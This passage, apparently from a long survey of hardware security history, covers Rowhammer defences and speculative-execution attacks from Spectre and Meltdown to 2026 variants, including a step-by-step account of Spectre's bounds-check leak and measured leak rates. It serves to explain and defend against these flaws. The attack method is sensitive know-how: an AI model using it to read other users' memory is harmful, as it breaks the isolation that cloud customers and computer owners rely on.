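The GPUThor attack defeated the defence that NVIDIA had recommended and took over the computer. Root (2026), in *GPUThor*, an article for the security company Kaspersky, calls it "partially effective", which seems too dismissive, and describes such attacks as largely theoretical. The attack does require running a program on the target's card, so the researchers advise cloud companies not to share a card between customers. *GPUBreach* notes that nobody had yet demonstrated Rowhammer on server GPUs with high-bandwidth memory, the kind in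 many AI data centres. However, separate laboratory tests have changed bits in one generation of that memory after about 20,000 openings.

### Defences with a guarantee

TRR was not guaranteed to catch every dangerous row. Taneja and Qureshi call a defence secure only if it limits how many times an attacker can open a row before its neighbours are refreshed. The limit must hold even if the attacker knows the whole design, apart from any random numbers it uses.

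Kim and colleagues had proposed a defence of this type in 2014. Their method, PARA, gives the neighbours of a row a small random chance of a refresh every time the row opens. The attacker cannot fool a tracker because there isn't one. Suppose changing a bit takes 3,000 openings of each of two neighbours, and each opening has a 1 in 150 chance of triggering a refresh. The chance of getting through all 6,000 without one is

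(1 − 1/150)⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁸.

Taneja and Qureshi aim for about one failure per bank in 10,000 years, roughly the rate of natural errors. PARA's drawback is that it refreshes rows even when nobody is attacking. With the settings above, a program that opens rows continuously loses 3.5 per cent of memory bandwidth under an efficient version of PARA and 28 per cent under a simple one. Intel built a similar random defence into some of its memory controllers.

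Per-row activation counting (PRAC), now part of the DDR5 standard, uses exact counts instead of chance. Every row has its own counter, so an attacker can't overload the tracker with decoys. When a counter reaches a set limit, the memory chip alerts the controller, which pauses normal work so that the chip can refresh the rows at risk. *Loaded Dice* (2026) points to two PRAC designs that remain secure even if fewer than 100 openings can change a bit, far below any threshold in the table.

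The chip has to update a counter every time it opens a row, which takes time. *CnC-PRAC* (2025) reports an average slowdown of up to 10 per cent for these two designs. Storing the counters in a separate part of the chip largely avoids the delay but can increase energy use by more than 10 per cent.

PRAC therefore offers the strongest guarantee of these defences, provided that the limit is low enough for the weakest cells, the refreshes reach every row that hammering can disturb, and the controller closes rows promptly enough to prevent RowPress. Counting would not have stopped Half-Double if the chip had refreshed only the nearest rows and ignored the disturbance those refreshes caused.

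Combining two sound defences can also create a new weakness. Microsoft's Cobalt 200 server processor uses Sigries, which counts the busiest rows in normal use and switches to random refreshes under heavy attack. Its designers knew that this switch could leave a brief gap, but believed that switching back was always safe. Taneja and Qureshi found that switching back could be unsafe, because the counter restarts at zero and misses the hundreds of openings a row could have kept from the random stage. They calculated that an attacker who targeted many parts of the memory in turn could cause a failure in about a second, compared with 13 years under PARA. Microsoft has not published the exact settings, so the one-second figure depends on their estimates. Taneja and Qureshi propose a replacement that sets both stages together and accounts for openings carried over between them.

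When Google published its account of Phoenix in September 2025, DDR5 computers on the market did not support PRAC. Some large cloud companies reuse memory modules from retired servers, and Taneja and Qureshi expect DDR5 modules that are vulnerable today to remain in use for more than a decade.

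## 2005 to 2018: cache attacks, Meltdown and Spectre

Rowhammer lets a program change memory that belongs to other programs. Spectre and Meltdown, announced together in January 2018, let a program read such memory. Both attacks exploit work that a processor does ahead of time and then discards, and they recover the results with a method for spying on caches that researchers had been developing since 2005.

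### How processors work ahead

Fast processors only appear to match the simple view described in *Notes from the Intelpocalypse* (Corbet, 2018), in which a processor carries out instructions one after another in a predictable way. A number from main memory can take several hundred cycles to arrive, and a processor that waited each time would be idle much of the time.

Caches reduce the wait by keeping copies of recently used data nearby, in blocks called lines, usually 64 or 128 bytes long. Reading one byte brings in its whole line. Modern Intel processors typically have three levels of cache. Each core, or processing unit, has two levels of its own, and all the cores share the third.

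Out-of-order execution uses the remaining waiting time. When one instruction stalls, the processor starts later ones that don't depend on it. It holds their results in a queue and commits them in program order, so if an instruction causes an error, such as a division by zero, the processor can discard the results of every instruction after it.

A branch is harder to handle, because the choice of next instruction may depend on a value that has not arrived. In speculative execution, the processor predicts the choice from what happened at earlier branches, saves its registers (the few numbers it is working on) and continues. A correct prediction saves hundreds of cycles. If the prediction is wrong, the processor restores the registers and has lost little time compared with waiting.

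When a processor discards the work it did on a wrong guess, it does not restore the cache, so a line that the work loaded stays there. Kocher, Genkin and colleagues write in *Spectre Attacks* (2018) that people had assumed wrong guesses had no security implications, because processors were designed to undo them.

### Spying through a shared cache

In late 2004 Colin Percival had just submitted his doctoral thesis and was reading Intel's manual on writing fast programs. Hyper-Threading runs two programs on one core at once, and the manual warned that they would slow each other down if both laid out their memory in a certain common way. Percival (2018) recalls in *Some thoughts on Spectre and Meltdown* that this led him to think a program could measure how much another was slowing it down and work out what the other was doing.

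Percival presented the attack in *Cache Missing for Fun and Profit* in May 2005. The Pentium 4's innermost cache had 128 lines in 32 groups, and data from any given address could go into only one group. His spy program filled the cache with its own data and then repeatedly timed reads of each group. Reading an undisturbed group took about 120 cycles. When the victim used an address belonging to a group, it pushed out some of the spy's data there, and the spy's next read of that group could take more than 170 cycles.

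Percival first measured how fast two cooperating programs could communicate this way. They could send 32 bits about every 5,000 cycles, or about 18 million raw bits a second on his 2.8-gigahertz processor, with up to a quarter of the bits wrong. At that error rate, each raw bit carries 0.19 bits of information by the formula given earlier for Lampson's noisy channel, for a total of about 420 kilobytes a second. Percival's figure is 400 kilobytes a second.

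He then ran the spy program while OpenSSL made an RSA signature. Squaring and multiplication left different traces in the cache, and their sequence revealed about 200 of the 512 bits in each secret exponent. Each multiplication also read a number from a precomputed table, and the cache groups it disturbed narrowed down which number it had used. This revealed another 110 bits, bringing the total to enough to find the key easily. One signature was sufficient if the machine was doing little else.

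Daniel Bernstein also published a cache attack in 2005, on AES. Looking up an entry in one of the cipher's tables takes longer if the entry is not in the cache, so the time for a whole encryption depends on the key. Bernstein measured the victim's running time, as Kocher had done a decade earlier, while Percival's spy read the traces that the victim left in the machine. Three months after Percival's talk, Osvik, Shamir and Tromer (2005), in *Cache attacks and countermeasures*, used such traces to recover the AES key of an encrypted Linux disk. They needed 800 writes to the disk, which took 65 milliseconds.

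CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, thought that similar techniques would probably work on other processors that ran several programs on a core at once. In *Re*, a reply on the Linux developers' mailing list, Isaacson (2005) praised the work but doubted that the attack was practical on a busy machine, where the operating system would keep moving the spy program away from its victim.

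Flush+Reload, which Yuval Yarom and Katrina Falkner published in 2013, weakened that objection because the spy and the victim could run on different cores. It relies on memory that both can read, such as a system library, because the operating system usually keeps one copy for all programs to share. The spy removes a line of that memory from the cache, using the same instruction that Seaborn and Dullien used for Rowhammer. It then waits and times a read of the line. A fast read means that the victim used the line during the wait.

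All these attacks required a victim program whose memory accesses depended on secret data. Constant-time code removed that dependence, so a carefully written program seemed safe from them.

### Spectre's bounds check

Programs constantly check that a request falls within its permitted range. Kocher and colleagues explain Spectre with a check of this kind, which in slightly simplified form is:

```
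if (x < length)
    y = table[data[x] * 256];
```

Here *x* is a number from an untrusted source, and *data* is a list with *length* entries. If the processor ran the two lines strictly in order, nobody could use them to read anything outside the list. The attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker runs the code several times with valid values of *x*, which trains the predictor to expect that the check will pass.
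2. The attacker makes sure that *length* and *table* are not in the cache, then supplies an *x* far out of range, chosen so that *data*[*x*] is a secret byte elsewhere in the victim's memory.
3. The processor has to wait for *length*. It predicts that the check will pass and reads the secret byte in advance.
4. It multiplies the byte by 256 and loads that entry of *table*. If the secret is the letter S, which computers store as 83, it loads entry 21,248.
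5. The value of *length* arrives and the check fails. The processor restores its registers, but the line from *table* stays in the cache.
6. The attacker times a read of each of the 256 entries the processor might have loaded. Number 83 is fast and the others are slow.

Multiplying by 256 puts each possible value on a different cache line. The attacker can read the rest of the memory one byte at a time by repeating the attack with other values of *x*. An attacker who cannot read *table* directly can fill the cache with their own data, as Percival did, and see which of it has been evicted.

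Percival explains the leak with a story about his girlfriend, who will not tell him when her passport expires. He announces a holiday without saying where, and she renews the passport in case they are going to Europe. They go to Ottawa, where she doesn't need it, but he has learned from the renewal that it was about to expire.

A processor can run many instructions speculatively before it corrects a wrong guess. On the laptop that Kocher and colleagues used most, which had an Intel i7-4650U processor, the Spectre attack still worked with up to 188 simple instructions between the check and the leak. Their unoptimised program read about 10 kilobytes a second. At that rate, reading a 256-bit key takes about three milliseconds if the attacker knows where it is, while searching a gigabyte of memory takes 28 hours.

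They also wrote a version in JavaScript that read private memory from the Chrome process running it. Chrome's developers had made its clock less precise to prevent timing attacks, so they ran a second thread that counted continuously and used its count as a clock. Percival had pointed out in 2005 that a counting thread could replace a missing clock.

Another version of Spectre misleads the processor about where a branch goes. Some branches jump to an address that the program looks up as it runs, and the processor predicts the destination from a table of recent jumps. On the Intel chips tested, the table used only part of each address and did not distinguish one program's jumps from another's. An attacker could therefore train the table from a separate program and make the processor speculatively execute almost any fragment of the victim's own code. This resembles return-oriented programming,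 except that the victim need not contain a bug. In their demonstration on Windows, the researchers used two instructions from a standard system library.

Constant-time code is not enough against Spectre, because the code that leaks a secret may have no reason to use it. Gruss (2020), in *Transient-Execution Attacks and Defenses*, separates such attacks from side-channel attacks for a similar reason. A side-channel attacker infers a secret and may be wrong, like someone who sees a lit window and infers that the owner is at home. Spectre obtains the data itself and uses the cache only to transmit it. Randal classes Spectre and Meltdown mainly as fault attacks, since the attacker begins by making the processor do something it should not. Under either classification, a program could pass every check its reviewers knew of and still leak the contents of its memory.

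### Meltdown's forbidden read

Meltdown breaks the barrier between ordinary programs and the kernel, the core of the operating system. Operating systems listed the kernel's memory in every program's page tables to make switching between the program and the kernel fast, and marked that memory off limits to the program. Many also listed all of the machine's physical memory there. A program that tried to read such an address caused an exception, an error signal that normally ends the program.

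*Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2020) describes how vulnerable processors fetched forbidden data and let later instructions calculate with it before dealing with the exception. The attacker's program reads a forbidden byte and immediately uses its value to choose which of 256 pages of its own memory to load from. The processor then raises the exception and discards the results of both steps, but part of the chosen page stays in the cache. Flush+Reload identifies that page, which reveals the byte's value. To keep the exception from ending the attack, the attacker can have a disposable copy of the program do the reading and crash.

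| | Spectre | Meltdown |
|---|---|---|
| False assumption | Wrong guesses leave nothing useful behind | A forbidden read gives the program nothing |
| Code that reads the secret | Usually the victim's | The attacker's |
| Memory exposed | Whatever the misled program may read | The kernel's, and often all physical memory |
| Measured rate | About 10 KB a second | 3.2 to 503 KiB a second |
| Processors | Intel, AMD, and Arm-based chips from Samsung and Qualcomm | Most Intel, all IBM Power, some Arm-based; not AMD |

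At its top speed, Meltdown copies a gigabyte in about 35 minutes. It also needs no suitable code in the victim, whereas a Spectre attacker has to find such code and adapt the attack to it. But Meltdown was easier to stop. According to Gruss, most of the vulnerable processors would have been vulnerable even without branch prediction, because the fault lay in the late permission check. AMD's chips blocked the forbidden read even when working ahead, so processors could gain speed by working ahead without having this flaw.

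Intel (2018) said that a processor could be susceptible to these methods and still be working within its intended functional specification. That defence is fair for Spectre but weaker for Meltdown. The processor never officially gave the program a forbidden value, but customers had understood the barrier around the kernel to stop programs from reading what was behind it. Percival reports that the most common reaction among security people was "Intel CPUs are doing what???"

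### Warnings from 1995 to 2017

Intel's first x86 processor with speculative execution was the Pentium Pro of 1995, according to Hackaday's *Spectre and Meltdown Attackers Always Have the Advantage* (2018). In May of that year, before the chip went on sale, Sibert, Porras and Lindell examined its predecessors in *The Intel 80×86 processor architecture* (1995), as part of an NSA programme for evaluating commercial products. They argued that people scrutinised hardware protection far less than software, and that this was becoming harder to justify as chips grew more complex. They also warned that programs could communicate through cache timing. Their concerns about hardware and the cache proved correct, although the chips they examined did not yet speculate.

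In his 2005 paper, Percival recommended that chip makers prevent programs that share a core from pushing out each other's cached data, and that programmers rewrite cryptographic libraries. Randal also credits him with exploring the risks of speculative execution, which seems too generous. The paper mentions out-of-order execution only as a way to make processors faster and does not discuss speculation, and Percival later said that the 2018 attacks exploited "an entirely new angle." He had shown how to receive leaked data through the cache but did not foresee that an attacker could make the processor leak any secret it could reach. In 2006, Zhenghong Wang and Ruby Lee did consider speculation, but as a covert channel.

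The next clues came from attempts to find the kernel in memory. Operating systems had begun to place it at a random address so that an attacker who discovered a bug would not know which address to target. In 2013 Ralf Hund, Carsten Willems and Thorsten Holz showed that a program could locate the kernel by trying to read forbidden addresses and timing the exceptions. The timing depended on whether an address was in use, so the processor was evidently doing part of the forbidden read before raising the exception. This revealed the layout of the kernel's memory, but they did not show that the contents could leak too.

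In 2016 several groups found better ways to do the same thing. One group, including Gruss and the German malware analyst Anders Fogh, used an instruction for fetching data early. Dmitry Evtyushkin and colleagues used the branch predictor. That December, Ge, Yarom and Heiser (2016) reported that recent Intel processors had no effective way to clear the predictor's state between programs. They were studying covert channels, whereas Spectre attacks would later use the leftover state to steer a victim program.

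By then Gruss's group in Graz had seen speculative execution leak data without recognising it. In their 2016 experiments, data from kernel addresses occasionally turned up in the cache, which they attributed to the prefetch instruction. Intel contacted them about the work, could not reproduce this effect and decided not to pursue it. Gruss and colleagues worked out only years later that the cause was speculative execution inside the kernel. A graph in a paper they published in 2017 showed another tiny leak that they could not explain. Graphs in older papers by other groups also showed speculation changing the cache, but as noise that interfered with the experiments.

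Fogh came closest to foreseeing Meltdown. On 28 July 2017 he published a blog post that described its method and reported that he had tried it without success. According to Gruss, Fogh's code later turned out to work, unmodified, on certain machines. The post also mentioned unfinished work that had opened a "Pandora's box", a reference to Spectre.

### Several discoveries in one year

Fogh had raised the idea with Gruss a year earlier, at a conference in Las Vegas. Gruss replied that his students read kernel memory by accident all the time, so somebody would have noticed if it leaked. The Taipei Times reported in January 2018 that Gruss's colleague Michael Schwarz thought Intel could not possibly have made such a large mistake.

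In March 2017 Fogh got an early Spectre-style attack working on his laptop while sitting in the audience at a conference talk. Later that month he proposed a joint project to the Graz group, who were busy and still sceptical. Jann Horn, a 22-year-old on Google's Project Zero team, found both Meltdown and Spectre that spring. The Taipei Times dates his discovery to April, while Gruss puts Spectre in May and Meltdown in June. Horn reported his findings to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June. Paul Kocher, who had started the study of timing attacks in 1995, found Spectre independently. He had recently left a full-time job and was studying the security tradeoffs of making processors faster.

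Two more groups built working Meltdown attacks at the end of the year. Thomas Prescher, a former Intel engineer at the German company Cyberus Technology, discussed Fogh's post with friends in late November. He tried the idea at home that night and had it working by two in the morning.

The Graz group got Meltdown working on 3 December, after becoming suspicious about the interest in KAISER, a patch they had written. KAISER hid the kernel's layout by removing nearly all of the kernel from each program's page tables. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were pressing Linux developers to adopt it without fully explaining why. Amazon had found that it made some operations take about 400 per cent longer, yet still wanted every Linux user to have it. The group thought companies were unlikely to accept such a slowdown just to hide a memory layout, and concluded that they knew of a more serious flaw. KAISER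 also stops Meltdown, because a program cannot read ahead from addresses that have been removed from its page tables.

These discoveries were only partly independent. Cyberus started from Fogh's post, and the Graz group had clues from the large companies' behaviour and from a year of conversations with Fogh. Only Fogh, Horn and Kocher seem to have started without any sign that someone else had found something.

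The companies planned to announce the flaws on 9 January 2018, 222 days after Horn's report. But an AMD engineer described the problem on a public mailing list, and on 2 January the news site The Register published an article about it. Several researchers reproduced the attacks within hours, and the companies brought the announcement forward to 3 January.

### A blind spot surrounded by published work

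Two days later, Fogh (2018) offered an explanation for the coincidence in *Behind the scenes of a bug collision*. He compared research on processors to mapping unknown country. Most of this research is academic, so researchers record what they find and everyone starts from the same frontier. By the end of 2016, they knew how to read the cache. They also knew that branch prediction leaked information and that processors carried forbidden reads further than necessary. Fogh described Meltdown as "a single blind spot on the map," surrounded by published work.

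Fogh calls this speculation. He chose the papers with hindsight, knowing which ones led to the answer, and he admits that other people would choose different ones. The timing supports him, though. There was no public sign of a discovery for about two decades, and then three people found the flaws within a few months. If the flaws had been equally easy to find since 1995, one person would probably have found them years earlier and published alone.

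Fogh's account puts less weight on how long some of the pieces had been available. Researchers later ran Spectre with a receiver like Percival's in place of Flush+Reload, so somebody could probably have built the attack in 2005. Schneier on Security's *More Spectre/Meltdown-Like Attacks* (2018) attributes the delay to chip designers concentrating on speed and lacking the expertise, while the people who had it were busy with ordinary software flaws. Fogh's own case fits this explanation, since processor bugs did not earn his employer money and he worked on them in his spare time. He returned to Meltdown in July partly because his climbing partner was injured.

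Disbelief also delayed the discovery. Gruss and Schwarz were among the people best qualified to find Meltdown, but they put off looking for it because they assumed Intel would have caught anything so serious. Each paper since 2005 had made the flaw a little easier to believe in and an attack easier to build, so the discovery looks more like the last of many steps than a single leap. That last step was quick for anyone who took the possibility seriously. Prescher needed one evening, even though the post he was working from reported that the attack had failed.

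## 2018 to 2026: why speculative attacks kept returning

By the evening of 3 January 2018, chip makers and programmers had an explanation of Spectre and Meltdown and working examples of both. Randal describes the result of six years and hundreds of papers as "a combinatorial explosion of variants and mitigations". In 2026 researchers were still reading protected memory on fully updated machines, even though knowing about a class of attack ought to make its next instance easier to prevent.

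A mitigation makes a known attack harder without removing its cause. Each new mitigation relied on an assumption about how processors behave, and several of these assumptions also proved false.

### Meltdown and the late permission check

Operating systems stopped Meltdown by adopting the design of KAISER, which relies on processors being unable to read ahead from an address missing from their page tables. The kernel now has its own tables, and the computer has to switch tables whenever a program calls the kernel, so the slowdown depends on how often that happens. Brendan Gregg, a performance engineer at Netflix, measured the slowdown at different call rates and expected it to be 0.1 to 6 per cent on the company's servers.

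Chip makers could also remove the cause. Canella, Van Bulck and colleagues explain in *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* that a processor can safely continue after a forbidden read if it gives later instructions a dummy value instead of the real data. AMD's chips already did this. The page table records whether a program may read an address, so designers only had to make the processor enforce that permission in time. Intel began selling processors with a hardware fix in late 2018. Randal thinks flaws of this type can be fixed with a reasonably small loss of speed, although only Arm seems to have formally proved that some of its processors are immune to Meltdown.

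But related flaws kept appearing. In August 2018, Foreshadow read data from SGX enclaves by exploiting page-table entries marked as absent. In May 2019, several groups disclosed microarchitectural data sampling (MDS), which collects data left in small buffers inside a processor core. Each flaw needed its own fix, but designers could find where each one let the processor pass on forbidden data.

### Why Spectre has no equivalent fix

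In a Spectre attack, the victim program has permission to read the secret, so the processor cannot prevent the read by checking permissions earlier. Only the program's own check would prevent it, and the processor reads the secret before finishing that check. A processor that never guessed would be safe from Spectre but much slower, so designers have mostly tried to block particular predictors or particular ways of getting the secret out.

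Randal argues that an attacker could use any predictor to start the attack and any shared part of the processor's internal state to carry the secret. Canella and colleagues list four kinds of prediction that researchers had exploited by late 2018. Randal lists 17 sources of leaked information besides the ordinary data cache, including the memory chips and the processor's frequency. If every kind of prediction worked with every source, there would be 4 × 18 = 72 combinations, and stopping leaks through the data cache would leave 68.

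The real number is uncertain, because some combinations may be impractical and researchers keep finding new ones. In August 2026 AMD described a leak through the scheduler, which assigns work to the parts of the processor. Certain instructions repeat a step many times, and the number of repetitions affects timing that an attacker can measure. AMD called this a variant of known techniques rather than a new vulnerability. That classification is fair, but a defence that protects only the cache would not stop this leak.

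### Seven attacks found by classification

In November 2018, Canella and colleagues used the same variety to search for attacks. They drew a tree of all known attacks that exploit transient execution, the work a processor does ahead of time and then discards. The tree first separates attacks that begin with a wrong prediction from those that begin with an exception.

Canella and colleagues classified the prediction attacks by the predictor involved and by how the attacker trains it. The attacker can train it in the victim's program or in another one, using either the victim's own branch or a different branch that the predictor does not distinguish from it. That gives four training methods, or 12 combinations across three of the predictors. Other researchers had already demonstrated seven of these, and Canella and colleagues showed that the other five also worked.

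"A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses" examined the types of exception that a processor can raise. Two types that nobody had tested before leaked data, and six others did not. One of the two leaks worked on AMD processors, which people had assumed were immune to Meltdown-style attacks. Some attacks still worked on machines with patches meant to stop them.

Researchers can therefore search a known class of attacks methodically, but a classification tree only shows gaps between categories its makers have thought of. This tree sorted Meltdown-type attacks by the exception involved, not by the part of the processor that supplied the data, so nothing in it pointed to MDS. Some of the same researchers helped disclose MDS six months later.

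Researchers have since automated other parts of the search. AMD's *Efficient Symbolic Execution for Reviving Arbitrary Speculative Code Execution* responds to SymSpec, a tool that finds existing code fragments an attacker could exploit during speculation. The researcher behind it showed how to chain fragments when no single one is enough. AMD again saw no new vulnerability and said its existing guidance still applied.

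### Barriers and separate processes

Programmers can stop the bounds-check version of Spectre with a speculation barrier, an instruction that makes the processor wait for the result of a check before it continues. Chandler Carruth of Google found that putting one after every check reduced the number of requests a large server could handle by 62 per cent. An alternative that erases values when the processor has guessed wrongly reduced it by 29 per cent.

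Linux developers therefore protect only the places where they think an attacker can control the value being checked, which works only if they can find those places. A barrier must also stop speculation, and Canella and colleagues found that the usual instructions failed to do so on some chips.

Browsers face a harder problem because they run code from any page the user visits. Spectre can read whatever its victim's process can read, so in 2018 Google's Chrome began running each website in its own process. Its developers reported that this used 9 to 12 per cent more memory and made pages load up to 2.25 per cent more slowly. This isolates data only if everything in one process belongs to the same owner. Chrome grouped pages by registered domain, and in 2021 an attack called Spook.js showed that a page could steal data from another page on the same domain, even if different people ran them.

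### Retpolines and their successors

The other main version of Spectre trains the processor to predict the wrong destination for a jump. Google's defense, the retpoline, replaces the jump with a return, the instruction that normally ends a subroutine. Processors use a short list of recent calls to predict where a return will go. A retpoline puts the address of a harmless loop at the top of that list, so the processor runs the loop until the real destination is available. Google reported almost no loss of performance.

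This defence assumed that processors predict returns only from the list. In 2022 Johannes Wikner and Kaveh Razavi of ETH Zurich showed with Retbleed that some Intel processors use another predictor when the list runs empty, and that some AMD processors can mistake a return for a different kind of branch. The Linux patches slowed AMD machines by up to 14 per cent and Intel machines by up to 39 per cent.

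AMD's patch sent every return in the kernel through one protected return instruction. A year later, an attack called Inception defeated the patch by planting false addresses in the list the processor uses to predict where returns will go. AMD then introduced Safe RET, which puts a known address at the top of that list immediately before each return.

### Hardware limits on branch prediction

Newer Intel processors have enhanced Indirect Branch Restricted Speculation (eIBRS), which is meant to prevent predictions learned in ordinary programs from affecting the kernel. AMD has a similar feature. Such hardware changes have greatly reduced the overhead of some defences. In 2022 Jonathan Behrens, Adam Belay and Frans Kaashoek of MIT found that the overhead for programs that use the operating system heavily had fallen as much as tenfold, to about 3 per cent. A JavaScript test still lost about 20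 per cent of its performance, mainly because the overhead of the defence against Spectre's bounds-check version and a related one had not fallen much.

The separation was also incomplete. Predictors use a record of recent branches to choose between destinations, and in 2022 researchers found that a program could still manipulate this record before calling the kernel. At first the attack seemed to require adding code to the kernel, which Linux could forbid. In 2024 another team read kernel memory at 3.5 kilobytes a second without adding code.

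In 2025 Branch Privilege Injection exploited a delay in how Intel processors record branch predictions. If a program called the kernel at the right moment, the processor could record the program's prediction as the kernel's. Intel's fix slowed processors by up to 2.7 per cent. The same year, *VMScape* described a similar weakness between a cloud customer's virtual machine and the host, affecting all AMD Zen processors and older Intel ones.

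Some failures were plain mistakes. Wikner (2024), in *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation*, describes an Intel command that was supposed to clear all predictions of this kind but left some behind because of a bug in the processor's internal software. In 2025, the Training Solo attack showed a more fundamental problem, that even perfect separation would not be enough, because an attacker can get the kernel to mistrain its own predictor. *SpecIBT* (2026) attributes such bypasses to implementation errors, poor trade-offs between security and speed, and unclear or overly optimistic assumptions.

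### TONTOU: the gap after the wipe

Most of these defences clear or isolate the predictor before the processor uses it. As MIT News explains, the two steps can't happen at the same instant, and the gap may be only a few instructions long. In August 2026, Trujillo and Yan showed in *TONTOU* that an attacker can corrupt the predictor again during that gap.

They did so with interrupts, signals that make a processor pause its work and briefly run other kernel code. An ordinary program can set a timer that interrupts the kernel at a useful moment, and the interrupt code can then retrain the predictor. Programmers had assumed that interrupts would at most add noise, since the interrupt code belongs to the kernel.

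On an AMD Zen 2 machine with Linux's default mitigations, including Safe RET, the attack read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes a second with 92 per cent accuracy. It found the file containing the system's password hashes in five of ten attempts, taking 18 minutes. On Intel processors, Trujillo and Yan caused wrong predictions in the kernel but did not build a complete attack.

The companies responded differently:

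- AMD's *Safe RET Interrupt Vulnerability* (2026) linked the problem to the Linux version of Safe RET. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Linux has a fix, dated June.
- Intel paid the researchers a bonus but did not consider a fix necessary, because practical exploitation "depends on many factors". It said that existing guidance covered the attack, though that guidance does not mention interrupts.
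- Arm classed the attack as "passive leakage", against which it does not actively protect.

### Branch Target Reuse: predictions for deleted code

Many programs, including browsers and a part of the Linux kernel that runs small filters, generate machine code as they run. When such a program replaces code with new code in the same place in memory, the processor ensures that it runs the new version. Designers relied on this, but the processor may keep predictions based on the old code.

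*Branch Target Reuse* (2026), by the Amsterdam security group VUSec, describes how an attacker can use a leftover prediction to make the processor start speculating in the middle of the new code. The processor may then skip a safety check or treat harmless data as instructions. On recent Intel processors with all mitigations enabled, the attack read Linux kernel memory at 8 bytes a second. The researchers found the administrator's password hash by following the kernel's own records from one to the next instead of searching all of memory.

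Firefox and GraalVM were harder to attack. In Firefox, which has not fully separated websites into different processes, the researchers estimated that they could leak tens of bytes a second, but they did not complete an attack. In GraalVM, Oracle's system for running several programming languages, its own activity erased the predictions before the researchers could use them.

The chip makers said that software should use an existing command for clearing predictions. Linux now issues this command on every core before it reuses memory that held one of these filters, and Oracle has also deployed mitigations.

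### Cloudflare Workers and RISC-V chips

Two other results from August 2026 concern systems that lacked some of the usual protections. Cloudflare Workers runs small programs for many customers and puts many of them in the same process, because a separate process for each would use too much memory. It relies on the language sandbox and restrictions on clocks to keep customers apart. Several years earlier, Martin Schwarzl and colleagues, some of them at Cloudflare, had used Spectre to read another customer's data at 2 bits a minute. They proposed moving a program to its own process if its behaviour looked suspicious.

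In August, The Hacker News reported an attack that stole a login token from another customer's program at 12 bits a second, 360 times as fast. At that rate, stealing a 300-character token takes a little over three minutes.

RISC-V is an open instruction set that any company can use to design a processor. Many people thought the RISC-V chips on sale were too simple to be vulnerable to Spectre. *Spectre on RISC-V Silicon* (2026) reports tests of every commercially available RISC-V design that executes instructions out of order, all made by SiFive or T-Head. All were vulnerable, and the researchers read arbitrary kernel memory on real RISC-V hardware for the first time.

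Compilers, operating systems and applications had few defences for these chips, and the instruction set had no dedicated speculation barrier. The researchers tested which existing instructions stopped speculation and sent patches to the Linux developers, who accepted several. The conditions for an attack and the effect of each mitigation varied between chips, and *ProcReverser* (2026) gives this as a reason to test each processor separately.

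### SKYFALL: leftover data in AMD's cache

AMD's innermost cache saves time by predicting which of several slots holds the data a program wants. It bases the prediction on a short code calculated from the data's virtual address, the kind of address programs normally use, and different addresses can have the same code. In July 2025 AMD disclosed Transient Scheduler Attacks, some of which exploit these shared codes to read leftover data.

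In November 2026 *SKYFALL* showed that the processor also calculates codes from physical addresses and from addresses in its own internal memory. An attacker can therefore choose an ordinary address whose code matches that of data they are not allowed to read. AMD's earlier fixes also left gaps. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), if the host deliberately makes a protected virtual machine fail to start, the usual cleanup does not happen and some of the machine's saved data stays in the cache.

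The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine, which they had altered to pause while the key was in the processor's registers. They also read decrypted updates to the processor's internal software and data from a protected mode that the operating system cannot inspect. AMD issued a processor update dated 12 August and planned to give server makers the accompanying firmware in November. The same month, Google Cloud told customers about three other side-channel flaws in AMD server processors. Fixing them required operating-system patches and a full stop and restart of each virtual machine, according to The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026).

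### Has patching failed?

Randal thinks the present approach is losing. The common mitigations, even in combination, protect against only a small subset of the variants, and companies keep using older ones that slow machines down when better ones are available. The opposite view is that patches have made attacks slow, unreliable or dependent on special access. Measured leak rates allow a rough comparison:

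| Attack | Published | Best reported rate | Time to read a megabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectre | 2018 | 10 KB a second | 2 minutes |
| Retbleed, on AMD | 2022 | 3.9 KB a second | 4 minutes |
| Inception | 2023 | 39 bytes a second | 7 hours |
| Branch-history attack without added kernel code | 2024 | 3.5 KB a second | 5 minutes |
| Branch Privilege Injection | 2025 | 5.6 KB a second | 3 minutes |
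| Training Solo | 2025 | 17 KB a second | 1 minute |
| VMScape | 2025 | 32 bytes a second | 9 hours |
| TONTOU | 2026 | 5.47 bytes a second | 2 days |
| Branch Target Reuse | 2026 | 8 bytes a second | 35 hours |
| Cloudflare Workers | 2026 | 12 bits a second | 8 days |

The 2026 results fit the more optimistic view, but those of 2024 and 2025 do not. Training Solo was faster than the original Spectre demonstration, despite seven years of mitigations. The attacks also ran on different processors against different targets, so one year of slower attacks does not establish a trend.

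A low leak rate mainly protects people from an attacker who wants to copy everything. At TONTOU's speed, leaking a 256-bit key takes about six seconds once the attacker knows where it is. An attack that fails half the time is still useful to someone who can run it again.

TONTOU and the Linux version of Branch Target Reuse require the attacker to run a program on the target's machine. That is a real obstacle on most personal computers, but any customer of a shared server may be able to do it. SKYFALL requires control of the software that runs the virtual machines. An attacker with that control can already read an ordinary virtual machine's memory, so SKYFALL adds little there. But SEV-SNP is meant to protect virtual machines from this attacker, so the high privilege SKYFALL requires is not evidence that AMD's defences made attacks harder.

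The GraalVM test somewhat supports the idea that attacks have become harder, although its researchers thought better timing might overcome the obstacle. Hardly anyone had patched the RISC-V chips, so that result is not evidence that patching failed. It shows that eight years of public warnings had not led to protection for a new group of products, whose users had relied on the chips being simple.

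Vendors could usually stop an attack once somebody had shown it to them, often with only a modest loss of performance. But they repeatedly assumed that a predictor was safe because they had separated or cleared the part that the last attack had used. Someone who installs every update is therefore protected against many of the published attacks, but remains exposed to attacks that exploit a false assumption nobody has reported yet.

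## How long the flaws lay undiscovered, and how much they were used

Earlier cases give a rough idea of how long a false assumption can go unreported. In the table, the latent period runs from the first product known to have the weakness to the first public demonstration of an attack. A question mark means a date is doubtful.

| Attack class | First affected product | First written warning | First public demonstration | First known malicious use | Latent period |
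|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emanations | 1943 or earlier | 1967 | 1985 | 1956 (sound), 1960 (electrical) | At least 42 years |
| Self-copying compiler back doors | 1962? | 1974 | 1984 | None confirmed | 22 years? |
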